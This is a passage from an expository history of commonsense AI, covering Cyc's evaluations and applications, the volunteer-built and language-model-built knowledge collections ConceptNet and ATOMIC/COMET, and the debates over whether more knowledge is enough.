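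Lenat thought the exact number of assertions was misleading, since one general rule can replace many specific assertions. A knowledge base can therefore improve while getting smaller.

The target size for Cyc's knowledge base kept changing, as the count did. In 1991 Lenat hoped that Cyc would learn more easily by reading than by hand entry once it had about 10 million facts. In 1995 he put the critical mass at a million axioms, and in 2001 he expected Cyc to know as much as a typical person at 100 million. Because these thresholds were so far apart, nobody could tell from the size of the knowledge base how close Cyc was to learning by reading.

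By 2022 the project had used about 13 times the 150 person-years that the team had estimated for the encyclopedia. Based on the published totals, an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and less than $1 after 2015. Perhaps the existing knowledge had begun to make it easier to add more. But Cycorp was also doing more work for particular customers by then, and it's easier to formalize a bank's written procedures than to get people to spell out what they know about fruit and vegetables.

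Reading never became Cyc's main way of acquiring knowledge. Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that games and language software had sped up the work, but that people still checked that each new assertion was true by default, general enough and in the right microtheory. By then, some language software, including ChatGPT, was often better than Cyc at interpreting English, and had learned to do so without Cyc's knowledge base.

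### What the tests found

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly. He visited in 1994, ten years into the project, with a prepared list of questions. According to Finney's summary of his report, Cyc had an assertion that bread is food, but it couldn't infer that bread is not a drink, because nobody had entered that food and drink are normally different things. It had assertions that a lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connecting hunger with starvation. It could rank the planets by size but didn't have the size of any of them. It had information about the Earth's atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue.

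Pratt and his hosts tried very few of the questions on the prepared list because they were obviously too hard for Cyc. He later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning were not as good as claimed.

This was one short session with an early version, and some of the gaps would have been easy to fix. A single assertion that food and drink don't overlap would have covered bread, cheese and rice, although soup would have needed an exception. The result is still worrying because such broad rules were the project's specialty, and after a decade of writing them the team had missed a basic one. Finney's impression was that Cyc's answers depended on whether someone had entered the specific fact.

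Cycorp could point to a much better result from July 1998, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, evaluated systems in its High Performance Knowledge Bases program. According to a newspaper article that Finney quotes, each team received 300 pages of difficult material to program into its system, followed by a series of complicated strategic questions. Cyc reportedly scored better than the dozen other systems combined, but the newspaper got this information from Cycorp.

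The program's own 1998 account, by Paul Cohen and colleagues, shows why such a ranking is hard to interpret. In the international crisis part of the evaluation, DARPA compared two large systems that the contractors Teknowledge and SAIC assembled from several groups' work. Cyc was one component of Teknowledge's system, so the score also depended on the other components and on the people who prepared them.

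Finney saw no conflict between this success and Pratt's visit. Cyc was good at combining facts once people had entered them in terms it could use. The Pentagon test rewarded that ability because the teams had the source material and knew what the questions would be about. Pratt asked about things that people don't think to put in a briefing document.

The clearest comparison of Cyc with other systems came from Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded to build a program that could tutor students in science. In the pilot phase, Cycorp and two other teams each encoded the same 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus, then ran their systems on exam questions they had not seen. Chemists graded both the answers and the explanations. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate.

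Before the exam, the teams agreed on a classification of failures that distinguished mistakes in representing the chemistry from limitations of the inference engine and from correct answers with poor explanations. This classification is more informative than a total score because the failures need such different remedies. Adding knowledge helps only if the engine can use it, and a wrong equation has to be corrected however fast the engine is.

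Halo was a success for knowledge bases, but an expensive one. Allen gave Cycorp roughly $700,000 in 2003, or about $10,000 per page. Cyc also got no clear advantage from having far more general knowledge than either competitor. The reason may be the exam rather than Cyc, since a chemistry problem usually states everything needed to solve it except the chemistry, and solving it doesn't require an understanding of people's motives.

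Other researchers could try Cyc through ResearchCyc, a version Cycorp released for research. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran studied its usability and reported in 2010 that even a trained specialist who knew Cyc's ontology could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for an assertion. At three minutes each, filing a thousand assertions would take more than a working week. The hierarchy of microtheories helped less than it should have. The clothing microtheory, for example, appeared both directly under the most general microtheory and several levels further down, under the one about artifacts.

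Cycorp had hoped that outsiders would do much of the work. In 2001 it released part of Cyc for free as OpenCyc, and Lenat planned to make the rest public after a delay of two to two and a half years. The last version of OpenCyc came out in 2012. Cycorp stopped distributing it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc.

### What customers used it for

Cycorp's customers have included drug companies, banks and intelligence agencies, but only two applications are publicly documented in much detail. One helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, from about 2007. The researchers often needed to find groups of patients in the hospital's records, and normally had to ask a database specialist to write the query.

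A researcher could type a phrase such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve" into Cyc, which matched parts of the phrase to fragments of CycL and offered these as possible interpretations. The researcher clicked on the ones they meant, and Cyc combined them into a formal query, ran it on the records and showed how it had reached the answer.

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008, worked in much the same way. It covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks, in over 200,000 assertions. An analyst with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms. Cyc prompted the analyst to clarify anything ambiguous, such as whether "skating boy" meant a boy who was skating or one who skated for a living. Analysts could ask which terrorists were capable of learning to make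 which biological agents, even though nobody had stored the answer directly.

In both applications, people had chosen the subject and assembled the data in advance, and a user was there to pick the right interpretation. Cyc's general knowledge helped rule out readings that made no sense and link records that used different terms. This is useful, but the situation is very different for the grocery car at the stuck light, which has no one to give it a list of interpretations. MathCraft, a Cyc-based game in which sixth-graders tutor a simulated student, restricts its users even more by making them pick from choices Cyc generates instead of typing freely.

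The intelligence work also required Cyc to generate possibilities by itself, with mixed results. *U.S. News & World Report* reported in 2003 that Cyc had suggested terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, six months before someone did. For an attack on Hoover Dam, however, it proposed 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda to carry explosives. Each step in such a plan may be consistent with Cyc's information about dolphins, explosives and dams, but a person would reject the idea long before checking the steps.

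Lenat had anticipated modest uses of this kind. In 1993 he and his colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote that the most promising short-term applications were "mundane" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to mixed collections of databases. Two years later Lenat described a working prototype that checked tables for violations of common sense. It could flag an employee recorded as hired before he was born, or one listed as her own emergency contact. Decades later, such uses still made up most of Cyc's publicly known applications.

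### How much was achieved

Davis and Marcus, who favor giving machines explicit knowledge, concluded in 2015 that outsiders could hardly determine what Cyc had accomplished. Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Several organizations had evaluated Cyc but kept the results private. It wasn't clear how much of the knowledge base was about common sense and how much was about medical records or terrorism. There were also few published examples of Cyc reasoning about everyday matters.

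In notes written the following year, Davis said that most AI researchers, including many who worked on knowledge representation, regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He suggested that Cycorp could easily change their minds by choosing its own task, as IBM had done when it built Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and visibly excelling at it.

Cycorp could cite its decades in business as a different measure of success. Most expert-system companies of the 1980s were long gone. By Lenat's account, Cycorp had made a profit from the start, never taken on debt and remained almost entirely employee-owned. According to Cycorp, large companies in healthcare, finance and energy turned to Cyc where their investments in machine learning had not been enough, often because they needed answers they could audit.

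This is good evidence that Cyc was worth paying for, but the customers could have been paying for common sense, a well-made expert system or the skill of the people who built it. Lenat acknowledged in 2005 that the commercial route had a drawback. About half of the company's revenue came from government agencies, and he thought perhaps half of its funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

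Lenat's best argument that Cyc's general knowledge mattered came from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. In a 2019 talk, he said that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the researchers' queries had been there already. If so, earlier work on Cyc for other purposes had saved a great deal of work on this project, as he had promised in 1985.

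But a count of reused assertions can mislead. Almost any chain of reasoning about surgery will use assertions such as "an operation is an event" and "a patient is a person", which a much smaller medical ontology would also contain. To find out what Cyc's millions of other assertions contributed, someone would have to remove them and see which queries failed, and Cycorp has published no such comparison.

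Lenat considered the foundation more or less complete by 2016. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave Cyc's "doneness" as one reason for a new push to sell it. He said most of what was left to add belonged to specific fields such as finance or oncology. Marcus called Cyc a serious effort to deal with the subtlety of everyday inference and added, "I don't know what will emerge, but I am eager to see."

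Lenat died in 2023. In 2025, Cycorp was still marketing Cyc to businesses. It had not published a score on any standard test of machine common sense, not even on pronoun puzzles like the one about the police and the demonstrators, which Lenat had used since the 1990s to show why a program that reads would need Cyc.

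## Commonsense collections built by volunteers and by language models

Contributors to Cyc had to learn a formal language and a large ontology before they could enter anything. If slow entry was what held Cyc back, projects with faster entry should have come closer to common sense. Since 2000, researchers have gathered commonsense knowledge from volunteers, web pages and language models, and by 2021 they could get a new statement for about a tenth of a cent.

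### Open Mind Common Sense

In 2000, Push Singh of the MIT Media Lab launched Open Mind Common Sense, a website where anyone could type in things that everyone knows. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, argued that every ordinary person already has the knowledge machines lack, so the web could supply thousands of authors in place of Cyc's small team. He considered using Cyc's language but couldn't expect visitors to learn it, so the site accepted plain English.

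The site had about 25 activities. Some were templates with a blank to fill in, such as "A hammer is for ____" or "The effect of eating a sandwich is ____". In others, visitors wrote down what a reader would need to know to follow a short story. Given "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor," visitors added that Bob wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze, and that the doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck. The Cyc team was trying to write down the same unstated knowledge. By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed 400,000 pieces of knowledge to the site.

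A program still had to do something with the sentences. Translating them into logic was too hard, so Singh tried reasoning in English, using rules that turn some sentences into others. His demonstration was a search engine for people who type in their problem instead of what they need. When someone enters "My cat is sick", it reasons roughly as follows:

1. People care about their pets, and I am a person, so I care about my pets.
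2. My cat is sick, and a cat is a kind of pet, so my pet is sick.
3. I care about my pets, so I want my pets to be healthy.
4. A veterinarian makes sick pets healthy, so I want to call a veterinarian.

The program then searches for "call a veterinarian". This is a sensible result, but the rules only match patterns of words. The rule behind step 2 lets the program replace any noun with a broader one, so it would also turn "No cat can bark" into "No animal can bark". The example also skips a step, which human readers hardly notice because it is so obvious. The stored sentence was that veterinarians help sick animals, and none of the program's eight rules allows the step from animals to pets. Plain English made it much easier to enter knowledge, but it left the program without the distinctions that keep Cyc from making such mistakes.

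### ConceptNet

Singh's group later had a program convert the volunteers' sentences into a network called ConceptNet. Each link joins two words or short phrases and has a label for the relation between them:

```
(car, UsedFor, driving)
(child, AtLocation, classroom)
(fall off bicycle, Causes, get hurt)
```

In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) reported 1.6 million links drawn from 700,000 sentences by more than 14,000 people. By their count, Cyc had about as many after nearly twenty years, though the two systems store knowledge too differently for a close comparison. About 1.25 million of ConceptNet's links were generic associations, which record that two ideas are related but not how. Liu and Singh left careful deduction to Cyc but thought these associations were useful for guessing what a text is about, for instance that "chips" eaten with lunch are probably not computer chips.

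ConceptNet later grew much larger, but mostly by adding vocabulary. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with 36 relations and over 21 million links, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. Many of these links record that one word is a form of another, or that the Czech for "cold" is "studený". They are useful to a translator, but they wouldn't help a robot waiter decide what to do when it finds a cockroach in a wine glass.

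A link also leaves out the circumstances. Liu and Singh wanted a program to work out that someone who writes "I got fired today" is probably upset, and ConceptNet can connect getting fired with sadness and lack of money. But they acknowledged that people might be happy to lose a job they dislike. The link cannot record what the job was or how the person felt about it. Adding a second link from getting fired to happiness would leave the program with no way to choose between the two. Cyc can record such details about its named events.

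Words can be ambiguous too. ConceptNet has a single entry for "lead", so it stores facts about the metal together with facts about being in front. Speer and colleagues chose this design because text is also ambiguous, and a program can easily match the words in a text to a network with one entry per word.

Davis and Marcus compared the volunteers' work with systems that collect facts automatically from web pages. When they asked one web-based system what is made of wood, its top twenty answers included "this one" and "all". Another web-based system listed 9,047 examples of amphibians and none of poems. The volunteers' collection gave mostly reasonable answers to the question about wood, such as tables, chairs and pencils. But Davis and Marcus thought that crowds would not analyze basic subjects, such as time and space, as carefully as reliable reasoning requires. Volunteers can easily enter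 the fact that a cup holds coffee, but few would think to explain what happens to the coffee when the cup tips over.

### ATOMIC and COMET

ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2019, is a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. Many of the statements concern what people intend, feel and do next. Each starts from an event involving a person called X. The table shows the seven relations that deal with causes and effects.

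| Relation | What it adds to the event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X does it | X takes a new job because X wants to be self-sufficient |
| xNeed | What X had to do first | X learns to type fast, so X needed typing lessons |
| xReact | How X feels | X is not well liked, so X feels lonely |
| xWant | What X wants next | X and Y argue, so X wants to avoid Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X | X steals his grandfather's sword, so his grandfather punishes him |
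| xAttr | How others see X | X takes care of a monkey, so people see X as kind |
| HinderedBy | What could prevent it | X sings a song, unless X can't remember the lyrics |

For these seven relations, people wrote about 600,000 statements, covering 6,200 events. A program that only looks events up finds nothing for the many events that nobody entered. To fill this gap, researchers trained a language model, COMET, further on such statements. It takes an event and a relation and writes the rest of the statement, even when the event is new.

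Yejin Choi, who led the research project behind COMET, argued that a program should generate likely commonsense inferences when it needs them, in ordinary language. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) discusses a drawing of one monster running behind another in a tunnel. Viewers immediately see a chase, with an angry pursuer and a frightened victim, although the two faces are identical. They don't first consider and reject the possibility that the monsters are running backward. If they learn that the monsters are practicing a dance, they change their minds. Choi argued that there are far too many such inferences to list in advance, and that logic depends on somebody supplying the categories and rules beforehand.

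COMET can respond to far more events than a fixed collection covers. But unlike Cyc, it doesn't produce a chain of assertions that a reader could check, and it generates an answer whether or not the answer is good.

### A collection written by a language model

The examples in the table came from GPT-3. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the people who wrote ATOMIC. They showed GPT-3 small batches of events from the human collection, such as "X looks at flowers", and had it continue the list until it had produced 165,000 new events. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences per event for each of the seven relations. After the researchers removed duplicates and fragments, 6.5 million statements remained. They estimated the cost at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the much smaller human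 collection.

Paid raters accepted 78.5 percent of a sample of GPT-3's statements and 86.8 percent of human-written ones. To improve the quality, West and colleagues collected human judgments of 10,000 machine-written statements and used most of these judgments to train a second program to filter out bad statements. It learned to reject statements such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt." The strictest filter left 2.5 million statements, and raters accepted 96.4 percent of them. This filtered collection was about four times as large as the human-written one and more accurate, although the filter had probably also removed more than half of the acceptable statements.

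The smaller collection was also better for training. When West and colleagues trained a version of COMET on it, raters accepted 87.5 percent of the inferences it generated about events absent from its training data. The figure was 78.4 percent after training on all 6.5 million statements and 81.5 percent after training on the human collection.

This is strong evidence that entering knowledge no longer has to be slow or expensive. It is weaker evidence about common sense, because the raters judged each statement by itself. "X starts running, so X gets in shape" is fine as a general remark but a poor guess about someone running for a bus. The filter could remove nonsense, but the remaining statements still did not specify the circumstances in which they applied. The project also left physical common sense, such as what happens to a dropped cup, for later work.

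### Did the collections help?

ConceptNet had an early success with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that related words get similar lists. Speer and colleagues adjusted the lists to bring each word closer to its neighbors in ConceptNet. The resulting system answered 56.1 percent of a set of SAT analogy questions correctly, tying the best earlier system and scoring slightly below the average human test-taker. It used ConceptNet to identify related words and did not draw conclusions from individual links.

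The most popular test for systems that were supposed to reason with ConceptNet's links was CommonsenseQA, a set of about 12,000 questions with five possible answers each. In one question, James decides not to print some cards because he wants to be more personal, and the system must pick the type of cards he chose instead. The answer is "handwritten," and ConceptNet has a link marking "print" and "handwritten" as opposites.

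A typical system combined ConceptNet with a language model in four steps:

1. It looked up the words of the question and one possible answer in ConceptNet and copied out the links among them.
2. A language model turned the text of the question and answer into a list of numbers.
3. A graph neural network did the same for the links. It gave each concept its own list of numbers and repeatedly updated it using the lists of neighboring concepts.
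4. The system combined the two results into a score, repeated the process for the other answers and chose the one with the highest score.

This seemed to work. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a language model alone answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly, and that adding a graph network called QA-GNN raised this to 73.4 percent. Researchers generally assumed that such systems followed meaningful paths through the graph, much as a person would.

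Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained a system with the real ConceptNet, then gave it damaged versions of the graph without changing the system further. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of their systems answered correctly on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

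| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate system without a graph) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Labels swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Links redirected to the wrong concepts | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Labels replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |

Damaging the graph hardly affected the system's score on OpenBookQA, even when almost all of the graph was gone. The system still scored 66.4 percent when Raman and colleagues replaced the output of its graph component with zeros. So most of its advantage over the system without a graph didn't depend on access to any links while answering. Perhaps training with the graph had improved the part that reads the text.

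On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all three crude kinds of damage wiped out the gain, so the system must have been using the links. In the last version, a program had learned to choose labels that made little sense but kept the accuracy high. For example, it relabeled the link from "print" to "handwritten" as NotDesires, which doesn't help a person answer the question about James. With these labels the system kept slightly more than half of its gain. People who rated the paths that the system relied on most found few of them relevant, even when the paths came from the original graph.

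To find a simpler explanation of what the graph networks were doing, Wang and colleagues removed parts of several networks. They found that they could discard the numbers representing each concept without losing accuracy, and that the types of links mattered more. So they tried a program that only counted the links of each type and learned a weight for each count. Combined with the language model, it answered 74.1 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, slightly more than QA-GNN. A more flexible counter reached 74.5 percent with about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN. Adding neighboring concepts that the question and answer didn't mention didn't improve accuracy further.

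These experiments make it hard to treat the higher scores as evidence of commonsense reasoning. A system can choose "handwritten" because it has the right kinds of links to the words in the question, without working out why James would want to write the cards himself. But the links did contain useful information, since counting them helped. Some of the benefit may come from the test itself, because its authors built the questions from ConceptNet. That can't explain all of it, because the flexible counter also raised the score on OpenBookQA, from 64.8 to 70.3 percent.

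Neither experiment tested an inference engine like Cyc's, which depends much more directly on what its assertions mean. If someone swapped the labels in Cyc at random, it would soon draw absurd conclusions. Multiple-choice questions are also a limited test of open-world competence, because someone has already thought of the right answer and listed it.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Wang and colleagues published their results, their counter scored 76.2 percent on the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard, while UnifiedQA, a language model about 30 times as large, scored 79.1 percent. General-purpose language models have since replaced most of these combined systems and can answer such questions without looking anything up in ConceptNet.

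### A new community resource

Researchers have kept using ConceptNet for smaller jobs. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) describes using it to build sets of related concepts by following links such as MadeOf and PartOf. The paper argues for ConceptNet over GPT-3 because a language model may give a different list each time, while a fixed graph lets other researchers reproduce the list.

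More than 50 researchers met at a 2025 workshop to discuss what a modern successor to Cyc should look like. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) proposed an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds. The collection would use more expressive languages than ConceptNet's, whose links are too limited for general-purpose knowledge. For instance, a bottle contains wine and wine contains alcohol, but "contains" means something different in each case.

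The proposal is meant to avoid several of Cyc's problems. The resource would be open, and the many groups contributing to it would spend less time arguing about how best to represent knowledge. Chaudhri and colleagues would judge it partly by whether it improved performance on actual tasks and whether people other than its creators used it. Robotics is one of their two main examples of a field that needs such a resource. Robots need everyday knowledge to plan, and developers still have to build it specially for each project.

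## The dispute over whether more knowledge is enough

Plans for a larger or better-organized knowledge base rest on the belief that missing knowledge is a large part of what holds machines back. Lenat argued this in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build the first expert systems. A longer version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, with a reply by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who doubted that explicit statements could contribute so much to a machine's competence.

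### The case for scale

Lenat and Feigenbaum started from their "knowledge principle", which holds that a program does a complex task well mainly because of its knowledge about that particular task. Their best evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that identified molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem, it had to work out how 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom were connected. The table shows how many structures remained possible as the program used more kinds of knowledge.

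| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

A faster computer could have searched through the millions of candidate structures, but the specialists' rules made that search unnecessary. First principles had ruled out only about a sixth of the remaining structures. The specialists' rules for interpreting one kind of measurement then ruled out all but one of the rest.

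Specialized rules also make expert systems brittle, so Lenat and Feigenbaum added the breadth hypothesis, which holds that a problem solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw an analogy with something specific from a distant field. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realize that the machine can still handle large parts but that a small one might fall through. An expert system that schedules the factory's machines would normally have no information about the plate, because the human schedulers whose rules it contains never needed to think about it.

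They acknowledged having less evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle, which is why they called breadth a hypothesis. Much of the evidence came from language. They looked at the lead story in that day's *Wall Street Journal*, about a lawsuit between two oil companies, in which Texaco had "lost" a ruling in a "battle" and the Supreme Court had "dismantled" its protection. Readers understand these words by analogy with fights and physical objects, so even a program for financial news would need everyday knowledge.

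Lenat and Feigenbaum's most controversial claim was that knowledge is all there is. A large knowledge base needs some form of control, meaning a way to decide which reasoning step to take next, but they thought intelligence did not depend on a clever control method that nobody had discovered. They argued that a strategy such as "if a proof is taking too long, try to disprove the statement" is itself knowledge and can go into the knowledge base with the rest. A standard evaluator, a fairly simple program that applies whatever rules fit, could then use such rules to choose a strategy, follow it for a while and decide when to switch.

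That left the question of how much knowledge a system would need. They cited three estimates, all of about a million concepts:

- Cyc's encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, and at 30 concepts per article this gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project planned one concept for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour. Over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, this comes to 800,000.

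Lenat and Feigenbaum described the estimates as independent, but each multiplies a known number by a guess. If people store 40 memories an hour instead of four, the total is eight million. They mentioned that counting the connections between brain cells gives a much larger number, but it was unclear how the brain stores memories in them. Based on the estimate of one million, they expected to need a decade, $50 million and about two centuries of one person's work. They also thought a system could manage with 20 to 50 percent of the total.

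Cyc has since come close enough to this target to pose a problem for its supporters. Lenat (1995) reported about a million axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. By 2015, according to Davis and Marcus, the version for outside researchers alone had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. That is half of the million that Lenat and Feigenbaum gave as the top of the range they thought would be enough. A supporter could reply that many of these concepts may have little to do with everyday life. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed in 1987 to settle such questions by building the knowledge base and seeing what happened, and the jump in ability they predicted did not come.

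### Naive physics

Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, argued for scale on different grounds. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto*, which he began circulating in 1978, he proposed to write down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world, including how liquids flow, what holds things up and what fits inside what. AI researchers at the time mostly worked on toy problems, such as stacking blocks on a table. Hayes thought formalizations of such small problems were bound to fail, because a symbol in a knowledge base gets its meaning from the axioms that connect it to other symbols, and a small formalization has too few axioms.

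The four assertions about Glass-7 describe a container that normally keeps liquid in but leaks if it is cracked. An English speaker knows what the words mean, but the inference engine has only the symbols, and nothing in this knowledge base makes it about glasses. All four assertions still make sense if we read "drinking glass" as "law firm", "container" as "organization", "liquid" as "secret", "pours into" as "confides to" and "cracked" as "infiltrated". An organization normally keeps in the secrets that someone confides to it, but it leaks if it is infiltrated.

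We can exclude the law firm by adding that a container has a weight and falls when nothing supports it. But then "weight", "falls" and "supports" need axioms too, and those bring in more concepts, such as surfaces and motion. Hayes expected this expansion to slow once most new axioms connected existing concepts. Until then, the formalization would be too sparse for its symbols to mean roughly what we want them to mean. On this view, someone who formalizes a twentieth of naive physics should expect less than a twentieth of the benefit.

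Supporters of large knowledge bases have a good answer to the common objection that every small formalization has been disappointing, because Hayes would have predicted this. However, he wanted many axioms for each concept, while Cyc's developers mainly wanted breadth. Lenat and Feigenbaum contrasted their approach with naive physics on this point. They planned to collect what encyclopedia writers assume their readers know about water, and they left a deeper theory of water to others. The published totals suggest that Cyc grew without gaining much of the density Hayes wanted. It had about ten axioms per concept in 1995, and the research version still had about ten facts per concept twenty years later. These averages are crude, because one general rule can apply to thousands of concepts.

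Hayes's program also ran into disagreement about what to write. He built much of his physics on "histories", connected pieces of space and time such as the whole region that a cup passes through as it falls from a table to the floor. McCarthy shared his faith in logic, but in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) he objected that starting from histories made most everyday physical reasoning needlessly cumbersome. He agreed that it wasn't obvious what to use instead.

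Nobody finished the formalization that Hayes had in mind. Later researchers mostly studied small areas one at a time, with some success. Davis and Marcus considered reasoning about dates and durations largely solved, and they praised qualitative reasoning, which uses the direction of a change instead of exact numbers. With this method, a program can conclude that heating a closed container of gas raises the pressure. But it can't use the same method to work out that a basketball rolls smoothly in any direction while an American football doesn't roll smoothly end over end, because this depends on the ball's three-dimensional shape. Research on spatial reasoning had produced more than a thousand papers over twenty years, but Davis and Marcus found that very little of it was relevant to any commonsense problem that might come up in practice.

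### McDermott's change of mind

Hayes had also advised researchers to write axioms for commonsense knowledge first and worry about programs later. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had taken this approach, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him with Hayes and McCarthy among the "logicists" who favored it. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott explained why he had given it up. He thought progress had been meager because the approach's supporters assumed, usually without saying so, that much of everyday reasoning is deduction or something close to it.

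The assumption that people mostly reason by deduction matters because a list of axioms doesn't do anything by itself. Logic determines what follows from the axioms, so if the assumption is right, we can tell what someone who believes them will conclude, even before a program exists. Otherwise, we have to look at the program to find out which conclusions it draws.

The car at the stuck light is a good example of a problem that takes more than deduction. Suppose its knowledge base contains the assertions that a signal can stay red because it is broken or because the street is closed for a parade, and the car also has the information that this signal has been red for five minutes. It can't deduce the cause, since either explanation fits. A person would make a guess about the cause and change it on hearing a marching band.

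A logicist could add a default rule that if a signal stays red for five minutes, it is normally broken. The engine would then reach the right conclusion on most days, and another rule about marching bands could cover the Fourth of July. But a person would have worked out the best explanation for each case in advance, and the rules don't show how someone finds an explanation for a situation they haven't met before. The engine could instead deduce all the possible explanations, but it would still need a way to choose between them.

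The journal *Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with responses from other researchers, many of whom agreed with much of it. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it. They thought he had understated the problems with logic. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called the critique valuable but somewhat superficial. McCarthy granted in his notes that some inference isn't deduction, but he still defended logic. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft from McCarthy's files, divides McDermott's difficulties into real and imaginary ones and adds several more, including how to handle exceptions to everyday rules. It is still optimistic but warns that solving all of them might take a long time.

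Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, offered the most useful reply. Doyle accepted that most reasoning isn't deductive but thought researchers could still describe a mind before programming it, by stating its preferences, plans and intentions as well as its beliefs. If the car prefers a short delay to a long one and intends to buy groceries, this rules out waiting at the light all afternoon, which the axioms about traffic signals could not do. But some program still has to weigh the preferences and act on them.

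McDermott's criticism is more damaging to Hayes than to Lenat. The Cyc team built programs from the start, and Cyc reasons with defaults and competing arguments as well as strict deduction. So the question for Cyc is whether a knowledge base with an inference engine is still missing something.

### The fragment argument

Brachman and Levesque call the contents of commonsense knowledge bases knowledge fragments. These are pieces of commonsense knowledge, or small, isolated sets of inferences, that are separate from any agent's goals, history and situation. In their view, a person supplies everything else. One of their examples is a 2019 article in which Lenat showed Cyc making sophisticated inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. Lenat had chosen the question and decided what Cyc should do with it. The answer had no bearing on any goal of Cyc's own, and Cyc did nothing differently afterward.

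Their argument has roughly the following steps:

1. Common sense is an ability, and it shows in how someone acts or interprets something odd.
2. A knowledge base with an inference engine draws conclusions when someone asks it to.
3. The user decides what to ask, why it matters and what to do with the answer.
4. More assertions let the engine answer more questions, but they leave these decisions with the user.
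5. Therefore, adding assertions will not give the system common sense.

The first step follows from Brachman and Levesque's definition. Davis's narrower definition doesn't require a system to act, but the car still has to decide whether to keep waiting, whichever definition is used.

The second and third steps accurately describe how people have used Cyc, but a knowledge base doesn't have to work this way. Lenat's own Automated Mathematician picked its next task from a list that it kept updating, without waiting for a question. McCarthy's proposed advice taker would have had the goal of being at the airport among its premises and would have acted on the conclusion of its deduction. Both designs put goals inside the system, but a person had still done most of the choosing. Lenat had written the heuristics for judging which tasks were most promising, and McCarthy had picked the 16 premises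 that the advice taker would need.

The two sides disagree mainly about the fourth step. It is plausible for assertions about glasses and parades, since a million more of them would not make the engine generate its own queries. But Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge base was also supposed to contain knowledge about how to reason. We could add the rule "If something you are waiting for takes much longer than usual, look for the reason." If an evaluator ran continuously and received information from the cameras, the car would then start looking for the reason for the delay at the light without a user's query. Another rule could tell it to look for a different way to reach its goal when the usual one is blocked. Adding assertions like these would transfer some of the user's decisions to the system.

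Brachman and Levesque could answer that the difference comes from the constantly running evaluator and its connections to the cameras and the steering. An assertion about when to look for reasons has no effect until something applies it. Lenat and Feigenbaum would not have disputed this, because they always assumed an evaluator and claimed only that it could be a simple and familiar kind of program. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much of the difficulty remains in the evaluator once people have written down as much knowledge as they can.

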